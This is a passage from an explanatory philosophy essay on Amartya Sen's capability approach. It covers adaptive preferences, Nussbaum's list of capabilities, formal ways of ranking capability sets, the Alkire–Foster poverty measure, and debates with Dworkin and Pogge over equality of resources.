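Robeyns thinks functionings can matter for other adults too. She argues that people often choose badly out of impulse or habit, and that a state with generous welfare rights may fairly expect people to learn to read or speak a language that will get them a job. Her point about impulse could justify interfering with almost anybody, which is presumably why she expects any paternalism to be modest.

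Options can also depend on what other people do. Suppose that each parent of a young child could take a demanding job if the other stayed at home. Considered separately, they have the same option, but only one of them can use it. If the father always does, the inequality will show up in what the parents actually do. One compromise, which Fleurbaey has defended, is to look at "refined" functionings. These describe what someone does together with the alternatives they had, so that fasting and starving count as different functionings.

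### Adaptive preferences

People have adaptive preferences when they stop wanting what they do not expect to get. In Sen's example, Nadia may be content because she has learned to expect little. Sen thought this was common among people society treats badly, such as the destitute and the long-term unemployed, who may have "the courage to desire little." They may value the same things as everyone else but have given up hope of getting them. A government that judged how well off people were by whether their desires were satisfied would then give the least help to some of the people who needed it most.

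Rawls's argument about expensive tastes also relied on people adjusting to what they have, but he drew a different lesson from it. If people adjust in this way, some cheap tastes may result from injustice. This gives us a reason to ask whether people with cheap tastes have had their fair share, though not a reason to subsidise expensive tastes.

Equality of capability could be paternalistic, because someone has to decide that contented people are missing something. Sen replies that people's judgements about what is valuable are distinct from their happiness and desires. Someone who has learned to be happy without a thing can still say they value it, and a government that helps them get it is not overruling them.

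This answers part of the worry, but judgements can also adapt. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people who are very sick but sincerely believe that their health is fine. Sen would ask what such people would value after serious and fearless reflection. That is a reasonable question, but someone else will often have to guess the answer.

Measuring options doesn't completely solve the problem either. A woman who grew up learning that paid work was not for her may never apply for jobs that are open to her, yet her capability set will look as large as her brother's. But Sen's argument does not imply that contented disabled people are fooling themselves. Nadia may be right that her life is good and still have a claim to a wheelchair.

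### What the ideal leaves open

Equal capability does not require equal resources, because one person may need more than another to get about. It does require governments to address shortfalls in capability directly where they can. If some people cannot read, for example, a higher income is not a substitute for teaching them. But some shortfalls, such as those caused by blindness, may be impossible to remove completely, and critics have complained that Sen does not say what a society owes people in those cases.

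A government can often increase a person's capability either by giving them more resources or by changing their surroundings. When Saudi Arabia still banned women from driving, women needed a private car and a chauffeur to travel alone. The government could have paid for the chauffeurs or lifted the ban. Sen's approach identifies what the women could not do and why, but does not by itself determine which remedy is right. Still, a society that agreed to guarantee everyone the ability to travel would have a strong reason to abolish a rule if it were the only thing stopping half the population.

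Equal capability also does not override every other value. Women generally live longer than men under the same conditions, largely for biological reasons. If all that mattered were an equal capability to live a long life, hospitals should favour men. Sen rejects this because giving women worse care would be unfair, even if the result were equal.

This is partly why he called basic capability equality only a partial guide. Strict equality also has a drawback, since stopping Tom from getting about would make him and Nadia equal too. In the lecture, Sen allowed that a society could instead use the same measure to give priority to the people with the least capability, or to help those whose capability would increase most.

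Sen left each society to weigh capabilities, but people don't have to agree on exact weights to reach some conclusions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people who think a unit of literacy is worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as a unit of health. All four would prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy. They will disagree about closer cases, and Sen thinks it better to leave those undecided than to invent precise weights.

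### Lists and thresholds

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who did more than anyone except Sen to develop the approach, thinks justice needs a definite list of central capabilities. Hers has ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She argues that a life lacking even one of them would fall short of human dignity, and wants every country's constitution to guarantee them.

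Nussbaum requires that everyone have at least a threshold level of each capability, and a government cannot make up for a shortfall in one by providing more of another. The requirement does not cover inequalities above the threshold. If everyone in a country can get an adequate education, for example, the requirement is met for education even if the children of the rich can get a far better one. Nussbaum accepts this and describes her theory as a partial and minimal account of justice. Her ideal therefore differs from equal capability, and a rich country can satisfy it more easily than it could achieve equality.

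The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks equality is mainly about how people relate to each other. In her view, people have a claim to the capabilities they need to escape oppressive relationships and to those necessary "for functioning as an equal citizen in a democratic state." This covers more than voting, because people who are ill, uneducated or very poor can hardly take part as equals. Play and contact with animals, which are on Nussbaum's list, would count only if citizenship depended on them.

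Sen refuses to endorse a single fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the people concerned should decide what matters through public discussion and democratic procedures, and that a list drawn up by theorists would leave too little room for this. Different purposes may also require different lists. A charity deciding how to spend its donations has little reason to use the same list as a country writing a constitution.

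Defenders of a list of capabilities argue that without one, nobody can say what a just society should aim for or when it has failed. Nussbaum adds that "freedom" is too broad a goal, because a just society has to limit some freedoms, such as the freedom to express racist views, and must therefore decide which ones are valuable. She also argues from adaptive preferences, since people who expect little may not ask for what they lack in public discussion, and the majority may not think of it for them.

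Nussbaum also answers the charge that she leaves no room for democracy. She keeps the list abstract, expects each country to interpret it in light of local conditions, and says that it is always open to revision. The political philosopher Rutger Claassen argues that her critics misunderstand the purpose of a philosopher's list, which can be a contribution to democratic debate that citizens are free to reject.

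On this reading, the gap between Nussbaum and Sen is fairly narrow. Sen has used particular selections of capabilities in his own work and agrees that a society can easily identify some basic ones, such as health, nutrition and shelter. They do disagree when a majority votes to leave a capability out. Nussbaum can then call the result unjust, whereas Sen can do so only if the discussion was unfair or the reasons were bad.

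Liberals influenced by Rawls object that any selection of capabilities favours some views of what makes a life good over others. They think a government should give people fair shares of all-purpose means and let them decide for themselves how to live. Sen replies that people with the same means will not be equally free to live as they choose, because their conversion factors differ. This shows that equal resources are less neutral than they look, but it does not remove the need to decide which capabilities count. The objection is weakest for capabilities that almost every plan of life requires, such as nourishment and mobility, and strongest for those like play.

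### Cohen's objection

G. A. Cohen agreed with Sen that a person who has learned to be cheerful despite hardship still has a claim to help. He also thought Sen had identified something important between the goods people have and the welfare they get from them, which earlier writers had missed. But he objected that Sen used "capability" for two different things.

In the 1979 lecture, Sen sometimes uses "capability" to mean an ability to act, but he also uses it for what goods do to human beings, which includes more than making them able to act. Food enables an adult to feed herself, but it also nourishes a baby who has no choice about being fed. A programme that kills malaria-carrying mosquitoes protects people who do nothing themselves and may not even know about it. These benefits plainly matter to an egalitarian, yet it seems wrong to call them abilities.

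Cohen later added that Sen's emphasis on freedom implied an "athletic" picture of human life. In *Capability and Freedom*, a defence of Sen, Pettit (2001) explains the charge that Sen's words, taken at face value, imply that life is valuable only so far as people actively choose most of what happens in it. On this view, someone who did well because others looked after them would not count as doing well.

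Sen counts the eradication of malaria as an increase in capability. It improves the lives open to people, although it gives them no additional options and removes the option of living in a malarial area. Cohen could answer that this stretches the meaning of freedom, since the residents may have had no control over whether the programme went ahead.

Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, notes that earlier defenders of the capability approach had accepted a stretched definition of capability, on which people can be free without controlling what happens to them. Begon prefers to keep control in the definition and drop the claim that capability covers everything that makes a life go well. On this view, benefits people receive passively are still good for them, but capabilities are the right goal for public policy, because there it matters that people control their lives as well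 as benefit.

Suppose one care agency gets Nadia up, washed and dressed whenever its staff are free, while another does so at the time she chooses. The result is the same, but only the second lets her decide when her day begins. Begon's account explains why that difference should matter to whoever funds the care. It works less well for a baby or a person with advanced dementia, who may be unable to exercise that kind of control. For them, a government would still have to assess functionings.

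## Measuring and comparing capability sets

To find out whether two people have equal capability, someone has to compare the lives open to each of them, most of which neither will ever live. Sen set out a notation for this in his short book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). Person $i$ has a bundle of goods $x_i$. The goods have characteristics $c(x_i)$, such as the calories in bread or the speed of a bicycle, which are the same whoever owns them. The person uses the goods in some way $f_i$, which results in a list of functionings:

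$$b_i = f_i(c(x_i))$$

Conversion factors enter through $f_i$, which is why it has a subscript and $c$ does not.

Now let $X_i$ be all the bundles of goods the person could obtain and $F_i$ all the ways they could use them. Their capability set is every list of functionings they could reach:

$$Q_i = \{\, f_i(c(x_i)) : f_i \in F_i,\; x_i \in X_i \,\}$$

The definition does not include how happy the person is or how much any functioning is worth. People can therefore agree about what Nadia can do and still disagree about whether she is as well off as Tom.

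### Tom and Nadia with 12 units each

Suppose Tom and Nadia each have 12 units of resources to spend on mobility, $m$, and nourishment, $n$. Nourishment costs each of them 1 per unit. Mobility costs Tom 1 per unit but costs Nadia 3, because she needs a wheelchair and taxis with ramps. Tom can reach any combination with $m+n \le 12$, and Nadia any combination with $3m+n \le 12$. Tom can reach every combination Nadia can, and many that she can't, so on any sensible view he has more capability.

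If the government moves $t$ units from Tom to Nadia, the limits become

$$m+n \le 12-t \qquad\text{and}\qquad 3m+n \le 12+t$$

For any $t$ between 0 and 6, each can reach combinations the other can't. At $t=3$, for example, Tom can have up to 9 units of mobility and Nadia only 5, but Nadia can have up to 15 units of nourishment and Tom only 9. From $t=6$ onwards, her set contains his.

In his 1985 lectures, Sen calls the rule that one life is better than another if it has more of something valuable and no less of anything else the "dominance partial ordering". Inclusion applies the same idea to sets and has the same weakness, since it cannot rank two sets when each contains something the other lacks. Here it gives no ranking for any transfer between 0 and 6, which are the transfers a government would want to choose between.

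There is also no $t$ at which Tom's and Nadia's sets are identical, because that would require equal maximum nourishment, which happens only at $t=0$, and equal maximum mobility, which happens only at $t=6$. Anyone who wants to equalise their capability by moving money therefore has to judge two different sets equally good, which requires a way of ranking sets.

One candidate is area. On a graph of $m$ against $n$, both sets are triangles, and they have the same area when

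$$\frac{(12-t)^2}{2} = \frac{(12+t)^2}{6}$$

which gives a transfer of about 3.2.

| Transfer | Most mobility (Tom, Nadia) | Most nourishment (Tom, Nadia) | Area (Tom, Nadia) | Who can have $m=4$ and $n=2$ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12, 4 | 12, 12 | 72, 24 | Tom |
| 2 | 10, 4.7 | 10, 14 | 50, 32.7 | Both |
| 3.2 | 8.8, 5.1 | 8.8, 15.2 | 38.6, 38.6 | Both |
| 6 | 6, 6 | 6, 18 | 18, 54 | Both |
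| 8 | 4, 6.7 | 4, 20 | 8, 66.7 | Nadia |

Comparisons by area depend on how each capability is measured. Switching from miles to kilometres makes no difference, because it multiplies both areas by the same number. But if $m$ is the distance a person can travel, the ground within their reach grows with $m^2$, which is an equally reasonable measure of mobility. If we plot $m^2$ instead of $m$, the areas are equal at a transfer of about 4.2, although nothing about Tom or Nadia has changed.

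A threshold avoids the problem. Suppose everyone should be able to have 4 units of mobility and 2 of nourishment at the same time. Tom needs 6 units of resources for this and Nadia needs 14, so any transfer of 2 to 6 units lets both of them reach the threshold. The government only has to check whether this combination lies in each person's set, without comparing the sets with each other. Measuring mobility by $m^2$ would only change the mobility threshold from 4 to 16.

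Mobility and nourishment have to be checked in combination. Without a transfer, Nadia can have 4 units of mobility or 2 units of nourishment, but not both, because she would have to spend everything she has on the mobility and would have nothing to eat.

The threshold also doesn't settle who should get the 4 units left over once both people have reached it. Tom keeps all of them if the transfer is 2, and Nadia gets all of them if it is 6. Someone who thinks justice requires nothing beyond the threshold can accept this, but an egalitarian still needs a ranking to decide how to divide them.

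### Counting options

Economists have asked how to rank sets of options by freedom of choice alone. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms. The options come from a finite list, and $A \succsim B$ means that the set $A$ offers at least as much freedom as the set $B$.

1. Sets with a single option all offer the same freedom, so $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
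2. Two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare. If $x$ is in neither set, then $A \succsim B$ exactly when $A \cup \{x\} \succsim B \cup \{x\}$.

Each of these sounds harmless. Together, and assuming the ranking is transitive, they imply that the set with more options always offers more freedom, and that sets with equally many options tie:

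$$A \succsim B \iff |A| \ge |B|$$

Pairs of options show why. The first axiom implies $\{a\} \sim \{c\}$, and adding $b$ to both gives $\{a,b\} \sim \{b,c\}$. It also implies $\{b\} \sim \{d\}$, and adding $c$ to both gives $\{b,c\} \sim \{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\} \sim \{c,d\}$, whatever the four options are. The same steps work for larger sets of equal size, and the second axiom then ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

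Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive" principle, and the theorem is best read as a warning against it. Suppose Nadia's town has a blue taxi with a ramp, and the council will add either an identical red taxi or a bus with a ramp. Counting ranks these equally, since she would have two options either way. But the bus would give her a different way to travel, while the red taxi would hardly add anything. The problem comes from the third axiom, which assumes that a new option adds as much to one set as to another, however similar it is to the options already there.

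Sen also criticised the first axiom. If a person prefers $x$ to $y$, he thinks the set $\{x\}$ is in an important sense better than the set $\{y\}$, even though neither offers a choice. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design*, a chapter on poverty measurement, quotes his reply to Pattanaik and Xu, in which he gave the example of adding the option of "being beheaded at dawn". Adding this option makes the set larger without obviously making anyone freer.

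Ryan (2012) points out in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides, that the framework takes the list of possible options as given before the axioms apply, and so ignores "negative" freedoms. Philosophers usually understand these as freedom from interference by other people.

Tom and Nadia can choose fractions of a unit, so each has infinitely many options and counting them can't show who has more. If they had to choose whole units, counting would put Tom slightly ahead at a transfer of 3, with 55 combinations to Nadia's 51, and Nadia ahead at a transfer of 4, by 57 to 45. As the units get smaller, the transfer at which they tie approaches 3.2, which is also the transfer that makes the areas equal. Comparing areas is therefore a version of counting, and it has similar faults. Pattanaik and Xu (2000) returned to the problem for continuous sets like these in *On ranking opportunity sets in economic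 environments*, and found that different sets of plausible axioms lead to different types of ranking.

### Using preferences and diversity

A natural repair is to count only the options a reasonable person might choose. This excludes beheading, and it can also change the result in more ordinary cases. At a transfer of 3, many of the 106 whole-unit combinations leave Tom or Nadia with almost nothing to eat. If we drop those with less than 2 units of nourishment, Tom has 36 left and Nadia has 40, so the ranking reverses.

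Another way to handle similar options is to group them and count the groups, or to measure how far apart the options are. The two taxis then count as one option. But someone has to decide which differences matter. A red taxi and a blue one are the same for getting to work, but a male doctor and a female doctor may not be the same for a patient who has to undress. It is hard to see how to settle this without asking what people want the options for.

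One could also rank each set by the best option in it. Suppose everyone values combinations by $m^a n^{1-a}$, where $a$ is the weight they give to mobility. Tom and Nadia will each spend a share $a$ of their resources on mobility and the rest on nourishment, and their best options are equally good when

$$\frac{12+t}{12-t} = 3^a$$

If only nourishment matters, $a$ is 0 and no transfer is due. If only mobility matters, the right transfer is 6. Equal weights give 3.2, the same as equalising the areas, and a weight of two-thirds on mobility gives 4.2, the same as equalising the areas when we plotted $m^2$. So when we chose a scale for the graph, we were implicitly choosing weights.

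As in the example of literacy and health, rough agreement on weights can settle some cases. If everyone agrees that $a$ lies between one-third and two-thirds, then Tom is better off at any transfer below 2.2 and Nadia at any above 4.2. This leaves only transfers between 2.2 and 4.2 undecided, compared with all those between 0 and 6 under inclusion.

Sen distinguishes two sources for the weights. Self-evaluation uses the person's own judgement of how their life compares with other people's, and standard-evaluation uses values widely shared in their society. He thinks the choice depends on the purpose. If self-evaluation is used to set Nadia's transfer, and she has come to think that getting about isn't for people like her, she will give mobility a low weight and get little or nothing under the formula. Standard-evaluation avoids this problem, but it could also override a considered preference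 for staying at home.

Ranking sets by their best options also gives the other options no value. Sen imagines someone who can live in ways A, B, C or D and chooses A. If B, C and D disappear, the person still lives as before, but Sen thinks it is not absurd to say they have lost something. *Ranking Opportunity Sets* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 1994) therefore studies rankings that use both preferences and freedom of choice. A simple rule of this kind would compare the best options first and count the others only to break ties. It would rank the set containing only A below the original set, but any improvement in the best option, however small, would still outweigh the loss of all the others.

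### What surveys can observe

All of this assumes we know what is in each set. A survey can record that Tom stayed at home last month and ate well, but not where he could have gone. If there has been no transfer and he and Nadia each spend all 12 units on nourishment, their records will be identical, although Tom could have had three times as much mobility as Nadia.

With enough information about a person's resources and conversion factors, one could calculate their capability set without watching them choose. We did this for Tom and Nadia, but only because the example gave the cost of a unit of mobility, which ordinary surveys don't measure. An automated decision system would have to estimate such costs. In practice, most studies of capability use achieved functionings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as almost always easier to observe.

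Sen made such comparisons himself, with some success. World Bank figures from the early 1980s showed that income per head had grown far faster in China than in India since 1960. But projecting those growth rates backwards from 1982 implied that India had been much richer than China in 1960, which Sen called nonsense. Information about how people lived was more useful. Life expectancy was 67 in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. Sen also looked at inequality between the sexes in India. Family income doesn't show who gets what within the family, so he used figures on death, illness and undernourishment, which showed women and girls doing worse than men and boys.

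Achievements are good evidence of capability when nearly everyone would choose them if they could. Hardly anybody wants to die at 40, so a short life expectancy means people lack the ability to live longer. The inference is weak for travel, because some people like staying at home.

### The Alkire–Foster method

The most widely used way of turning such data into a measure comes from the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, wanted a method that would work with many dimensions and with data that only put people in order, such as a ranking of toilets from worst to best. It has five steps:

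1. Choose the dimensions, and set a cutoff $z_j$ for each. A person is deprived in dimension $j$ if their achievement is below $z_j$.
2. Give each dimension a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the dimensions in which person $i$ is deprived. This is their deprivation score, $c_i$.
4. Choose a second cutoff, $k$, and count a person as poor if $c_i \ge k$.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor, $H$, by the average score among the poor, $A$.

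The result is the adjusted headcount ratio:

$$M_0 = H \times A$$

Suppose 4 people in 10 are poor, two with a deprivation score of one-third and two with a score of two-thirds. Then the headcount ratio $H$ is 0.4, the average score among the poor $A$ is 0.5, and their product $M_0$ is 0.2. If one of the four also loses their water supply, $M_0$ rises but $H$ stays the same.

The cutoff method avoids the problem with scales because the same people fall below the cutoff on any scale that ranks achievements in the same order, provided the cutoff is converted to match. It also prevents a high achievement in one dimension from offsetting a deprivation in another. Nadia still counts as deprived in mobility if she gets about too little, however much she eats.

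The second cutoff is harder to defend. The union approach counts everyone with at least one deprivation as poor, and the intersection approach counts only those deprived in every dimension. Alkire and Foster think both fail when there are many dimensions. If ten deprivations each affected a tenth of the population independently, the union approach would count 65% of people as poor and the intersection approach almost nobody. They prefer an intermediate cutoff, which focuses on people with several deprivations at once.

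A measure that counts people as poor only if they have several deprivations can miss a single deprivation, however severe. Nussbaum does not allow a good result on one capability to make up for a shortfall in another, so she would have reason to prefer the union approach, which counts anyone with at least one deprivation as poor, even if that included most people.

Alkire and Foster describe $M_0$ as a measure of "unfreedom". *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* lists the conditions for this reading. The indicators must measure functionings or capabilities, or serve as proxies for them. People must generally want to reach the deprivation cutoffs, the weights must be defensible, and the second cutoff, $k$, must identify those who really lack capability. If $k$ is set above a single deprivation, people who go without one thing by choice, such as those who fast, are not counted as poor,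 but people who are forced to go without one thing are not counted either.

Counting is easier to defend when applied to deprivations. The chapter proves that if a measure treats all deprivations alike, never reverses the order of two people when both lose the same deprivation, and meets some standard conditions, it must rank people by how many deprivations they have, once they have enough to count as poor. This adapts Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, but Sen's complaint about beheading has much less force against it, because the options in their theorem could be anything, whereas the researcher chooses deprivations that nearly everybody wants to avoid. Anand and Sen argued in 1997 that people may agree more easily on a few unfreedoms than on a long list of freedoms.

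### The global poverty index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and a research centre at Oxford use this method for a global index, which they launched in 2010. It has ten indicators. Nutrition, child deaths, years of schooling and school attendance have a weight of 1/6 each, while cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets have 1/18 each. A household's score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived, and everyone in the household counts as poor if the score is at least one-third. For example, a household that cooks with wood, has no electricity, shares a toilet with its neighbours and has a child out of school scores exactly one-third. If the child goes back to school, the score falls to one-sixth and nobody in the household counts as poor.

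UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9%, are poor by this measure. More than half of the poor are children. According to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026), the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million on a like-for-like basis.

That increase is weaker evidence of shrinking capability than it sounds. Only 13 countries had new surveys. In the other 95, updated population estimates alone added 15.8 million people to the total. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people who are poor fell, but population growth still raised the number of poor people. Nigeria's case is clearer because both rose in the 2020s.

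The index works well for identifying people who suffer several basic deprivations together, in countries where few would accept them willingly. It is a much weaker measure of capability in general, and UNDP's *MPI 2025 FAQs* (2025) acknowledges that the indicators may reflect inputs, such as cooking fuel, or outputs, such as years of schooling, instead of capabilities. For example, the asset indicator does not class a household as deprived if it owns a car or truck, or any two items from a list that includes a radio, a refrigerator and a bicycle. The bicycle counts even if nobody in the household can ride it, although Sen's followers have used this same case to explain why owning things is not enough.

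Such an index would almost entirely overlook Nadia. None of the ten indicators measures whether a person can get about, so if her household had clean water, electricity and children in school, its deprivation score would be close to zero. The index also assesses each household as a whole, so it can't detect the inequalities between men and women that interested Sen. If one member has six years of schooling, nobody in the household counts as deprived of schooling. *Data and Analysis*, another chapter on poverty measurement, lists the homeless, nomads, prisoners and residents of nursing homes among the people surveys typically leave out. Better surveys could fix many of these faults, but even a perfect record of achievements would not include the options people turned down.

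### Options that depend on other people

So far we have given each person a separate capability set, but one person's options can depend on another's choices, as with the two parents who can't both take demanding jobs. Suppose the eight o'clock bus has one wheelchair space, and Nadia and her neighbour Omar would both need it. We then need the set of combinations they can reach jointly, which is smaller than the set of all pairings of her options with his. Adding up their individual capabilities would count the same space twice.

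Other capabilities exist only because people act together. Nobody can hold a public meeting or have a friendship alone, so some writers speak of collective capabilities. Robeyns answers that one can accept this and still hold that individuals are what ultimately matter. She seems right, but measuring a person's capability set is still a problem, because the set then depends on what others are willing to do.

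Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, builds such effects into the mathematics. Each capability is a function $f$ that takes the world from one state, $w$, to another, $f(w)$. A person can carry out several in a row, such as walking to a bus stop and then taking the bus. If $v(i,w)$ is the value of state $w$ to person $i$, and $C_i$ contains everything $i$ can do, including such sequences, then the value of $i$'s capabilities is that of the best state within reach:

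$$V(i,w,C_i) = \max_{f \in C_i} v(i,f(w))$$

A new public service $b$, such as a bus route, adds to what people can do. A person's gain from the service is the value of their capabilities with it minus the value without it.

This means a government can change conversion factors. Suppose a new bus with a ramp cuts the cost of Nadia's mobility from 3 units to 1, and that we value combinations by $m \times n$. With 12 units, the value of her best option rises from 12 to 36, the same as Tom's, which doesn't change. The bus also makes their two sets identical, which no transfer could do. If running it costs each of them 2 units, both can reach anything with $m+n \le 10$, and they have equal capability on any ranking of sets that treats them alike. Tom is also better off than if he gave up 3.2 units in an equal-area transfer.

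Parikh's main concern is that one person's new capability can harm another. In his example, Sona offers Ravi a car for $600. It cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him, so he gains $300 from the sale and she gains $100. If Ravi acquires a gun and threatens her, he can take the car for nothing, which leaves him $900 better off and Sona $500 worse off. The gun adds to his capabilities and reduces the value of hers. A law that punishes threats severely enough restores the original sale. Parikh also considers an independence condition, that using a capability changes nobody else's value, but he accepts that it often fails in the real world.

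A town can use the model to compare a bus route with a swimming pool, but only if it can put everybody's gains on a common scale, and comparisons of that kind made equality of welfare so hard to defend. The model also takes the maximum, so it ignores every option except the best one, and losing Sen's B, C and D would again make no difference to the result. Finally, $V$ measures what each person could achieve if everyone else stayed as they were. If Nadia and Omar both want the eight o'clock bus, the model will count its only wheelchair space as available to each of them.

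## Whether the two ideals differ in the end

Dworkin thought equality of capability was either equality of resources under another name or something worse. If it were the former, nobody would need to compare capability sets. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), which collects his papers on equality, he asked what exactly Sen wants people to be equally able to achieve, and considered two answers.

The first answer is that people should be equally able to achieve happiness, self-respect and success in life. Dworkin thought this was the same as equality of welfare. Pogge, in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, quotes him calling the idea "barely coherent and certainly bizarre", and Dworkin found the thought of a government trying to carry it out frightening. The second answer is that people should have equal personal resources, such as health and talent, and equal impersonal resources, such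 as money and land. How well they did would then depend on what they made of those resources. But Dworkin had been defending this ideal since 1981, so if Sen gives the second answer, he has no rival theory.

### Between goods and welfare

The first answer fits some of what capability theorists have written. Sen's examples of functionings include being happy, and Nussbaum's list includes being able to have pleasurable experiences. Pogge imagines two workers who do the same job equally well for the same hours, but one enjoys it and the other finds it painful. If enjoyment is one of the capabilities people should have equally, the second worker seems to have a claim to higher pay, just as under equality of welfare.

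But Sen's argument mostly relies on other capabilities, such as mobility. When Nadia is content, she has as much welfare as Tom but still can't get up a flight of steps, so equal mobility and equal welfare are different aims. Cohen calls this middle ground between goods and welfare "midfare". Equalising capabilities of this kind doesn't help the champagne drinker either because, as Pogge points out, capability theorists ask whether people can pursue the ends that human beings typically have, and nobody counts as less capable for having more ambitious ones. A capability theorist can therefore avoid Dworkin's first charge by leaving happiness off the list of capabilities.

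The second charge is harder to avoid. Dworkin counts physical powers as resources, so he and Sen agree that Nadia has a claim to help. Pogge thinks the two differ only in how they set and justify the amount of help.

That difference can be large. Suppose it would cost £80,000 a year to make Nadia as mobile as Tom, but the average buyer of Dworkin's imaginary insurance would want only £30,000 of cover. Equality of resources entitles her to £30,000 and no more. She still has a shortfall by the standard of equal capability, and a society that decides it can't afford to remove that shortfall is accepting some inequality for the sake of something else.

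In the exchange between Williams and Otsuka, Williams counts this limit on spending as a point in Dworkin's favour. Pogge objects that capability theorists have no such limit and must keep spending on the people with the greatest shortfalls for as long as the money helps any of them.

Dworkin could still say that he and Sen share one ideal but measure it differently. In *Dworkin on Capability* (2002), Williams disputed the claim that the two theories are the same, but he did not persuade Dworkin. Roland Pierik and Ingrid Robeyns later tried to settle the matter with a different kind of case, in which neither a person's body nor their wealth explains why they are worse off.

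### Maya and Daniel

Pierik and Robeyns argue that Dworkin's scheme compensates people for their natural endowments but not for their social endowments, the advantages and disadvantages they have because of other people's norms. Expectations about who should care for children and elderly relatives are an example.

Suppose Maya and Daniel are sister and brother, with the same qualifications, health and savings. Each could work 40 hours a week at £20 an hour and earn £800. Their mother needs 20 hours of care a week, and the whole family assumes a daughter will provide it. Maya goes part-time and earns £400. She could instead stay full-time and hire a carer for £300, but she would have only £500 left, and her relatives would think she had abandoned her mother. Daniel earns £800, and nobody thinks less of him for working full-time.

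Dworkin's auction and insurance don't account for this. Maya and Daniel have equal savings, so neither prefers the other's. They have equal talents too, and a policy against low earning power would pay Maya nothing because she could earn £800. Her lower income appears to result from an ambition to look after her mother. But the norm is a social conversion factor that shrinks her capability set. Unlike Maya, Daniel can have full pay, a mother who is well cared for and the good opinion of his family, all at once.

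However, Dworkin's theory includes more than the auction and the insurance. Clayton (2000) explains in *The Resources of Liberal Equality* that Dworkin treats liberty and equality as parts of one ideal, which supports legal rights to free association and special protection against discrimination. If Maya's employer passes her over for promotion because it assumes that daughters will leave, the employer has acted wrongly under Dworkin's theory.

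Dworkin also has a principle of independence, which requires the auction to bring the victims of prejudice as close as possible to the position they would be in without it. Survivors could not, for example, pool their shells to keep a group they despised off the best land. Browne and Stears, in *Capabilities, Resources and Systematic Injustice*, develop this principle into an answer to inequality between the sexes. They argue that it can deal with structural inequalities that the capability approach overlooks.

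Without the norm, Maya and Daniel might share the care, work 30 hours each and earn £600 each. If the norm counts as prejudice, Dworkin's theory should try to bring Maya closer to that position. But it may not be prejudice, since her relatives may love and admire her, and she may share their view of what daughters owe their mothers. Dworkin can't object to every disadvantage that comes from what other people want, because those wants set the prices in his auction. He needs a way to decide which wants and attitudes should be allowed to affect a person's share. Contempt clearly shouldn't, but it is much less clear whether an affectionate expectation should.

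Dworkin could also widen the envy test. In one of Clayton's examples, two people have the same goals but one lives in more favourable surroundings. Both would prefer those surroundings, so by this test the inequality is unfair. Maya would likewise prefer to live with the expectations that her family has of Daniel. If such expectations count as resources, the distribution fails the test and she has a complaint. But a person's resources would then include how other people's attitudes affect what she can do, and it would be at least as accurate to say that Dworkin had adopted Sen's ideal as the reverse.

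The capability approach is also incomplete here, because it accounts for Maya having fewer options but not for why she has fewer. Pogge quotes Sen's admission that a violation of someone's liberty and an illness may reduce their capability in exactly the same way, and that a theory of justice can't ignore the difference between the two. A capability theorist therefore needs another principle to decide whether Maya should get money or Daniel should do his share.

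Even so, I think the two ideals differ. Equality of capability lets us identify Maya's disadvantage directly, while equality of resources does so only if we first decide that the norm is unjust.

### Pogge's defence of resources

Pogge thinks that Dworkin and Sen are both wrong to treat compensation for natural differences between people as a demand of justice. Like Rawls, he counts things such as rights, income and education as resources, but he leaves out bodily powers. On his view, we should judge people's shares by what human beings in general need, without asking how well a particular person converts resources into functionings.

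He argues that such a standard can handle most of the cases used against it. A pregnant woman needs more food because she is feeding two people. Old people need different things from young people, but everyone who lives long enough will be both, so we can compare whole lives. A job in Alaska at $910 a month is worse than the same job in San Diego at $900, because the worker has to buy a heavy coat and heat a house, and we can subtract those costs from the pay. Many disabilities result from poverty, pollution or traffic, and a society that caused them owes redress.

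Pogge also has an answer for some disabilities that nobody caused. A city whose traffic signals use only lights has designed its streets for sighted people, and it can make up for this by giving blind people free guide dogs. He prefers this justification to one based on capability because the city admits to treating blind people worse and doesn't describe them as deficient. But if the signals also make a sound, blind people may have no claim of justice to the dogs, even though they still can't get around as well as everyone else.

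He also warns that the capability approach may weaken the case for women's equality by presenting women as people who need compensation for inferior endowments, when they need others to remove barriers. This is a good reason not to describe Maya as deficient. But capability theorists can also call for removing barriers, and her case shows why looking at what people can do helps to find those barriers.

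Pogge's other main argument is that a public standard of justice has to be specific enough for officials to work out who owes what to whom. To compensate people for their endowments as a whole, a government would need an agreed list of capabilities, a measure for each, weights to combine them and a way to use these to value each person's endowments. He asks whether Stephen Hawking, who had a severe motor neuron disease, was worse endowed overall than most people, and whether justice required taxing labourers and clerks to make him more mobile. He also thinks that ranking people is a social loss, because we can otherwise see human differences as variety, with nobody better or worse overall.

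Talent is no easier to assess. Pogge writes a person's contribution to production as

$$C = L \times H \times N$$

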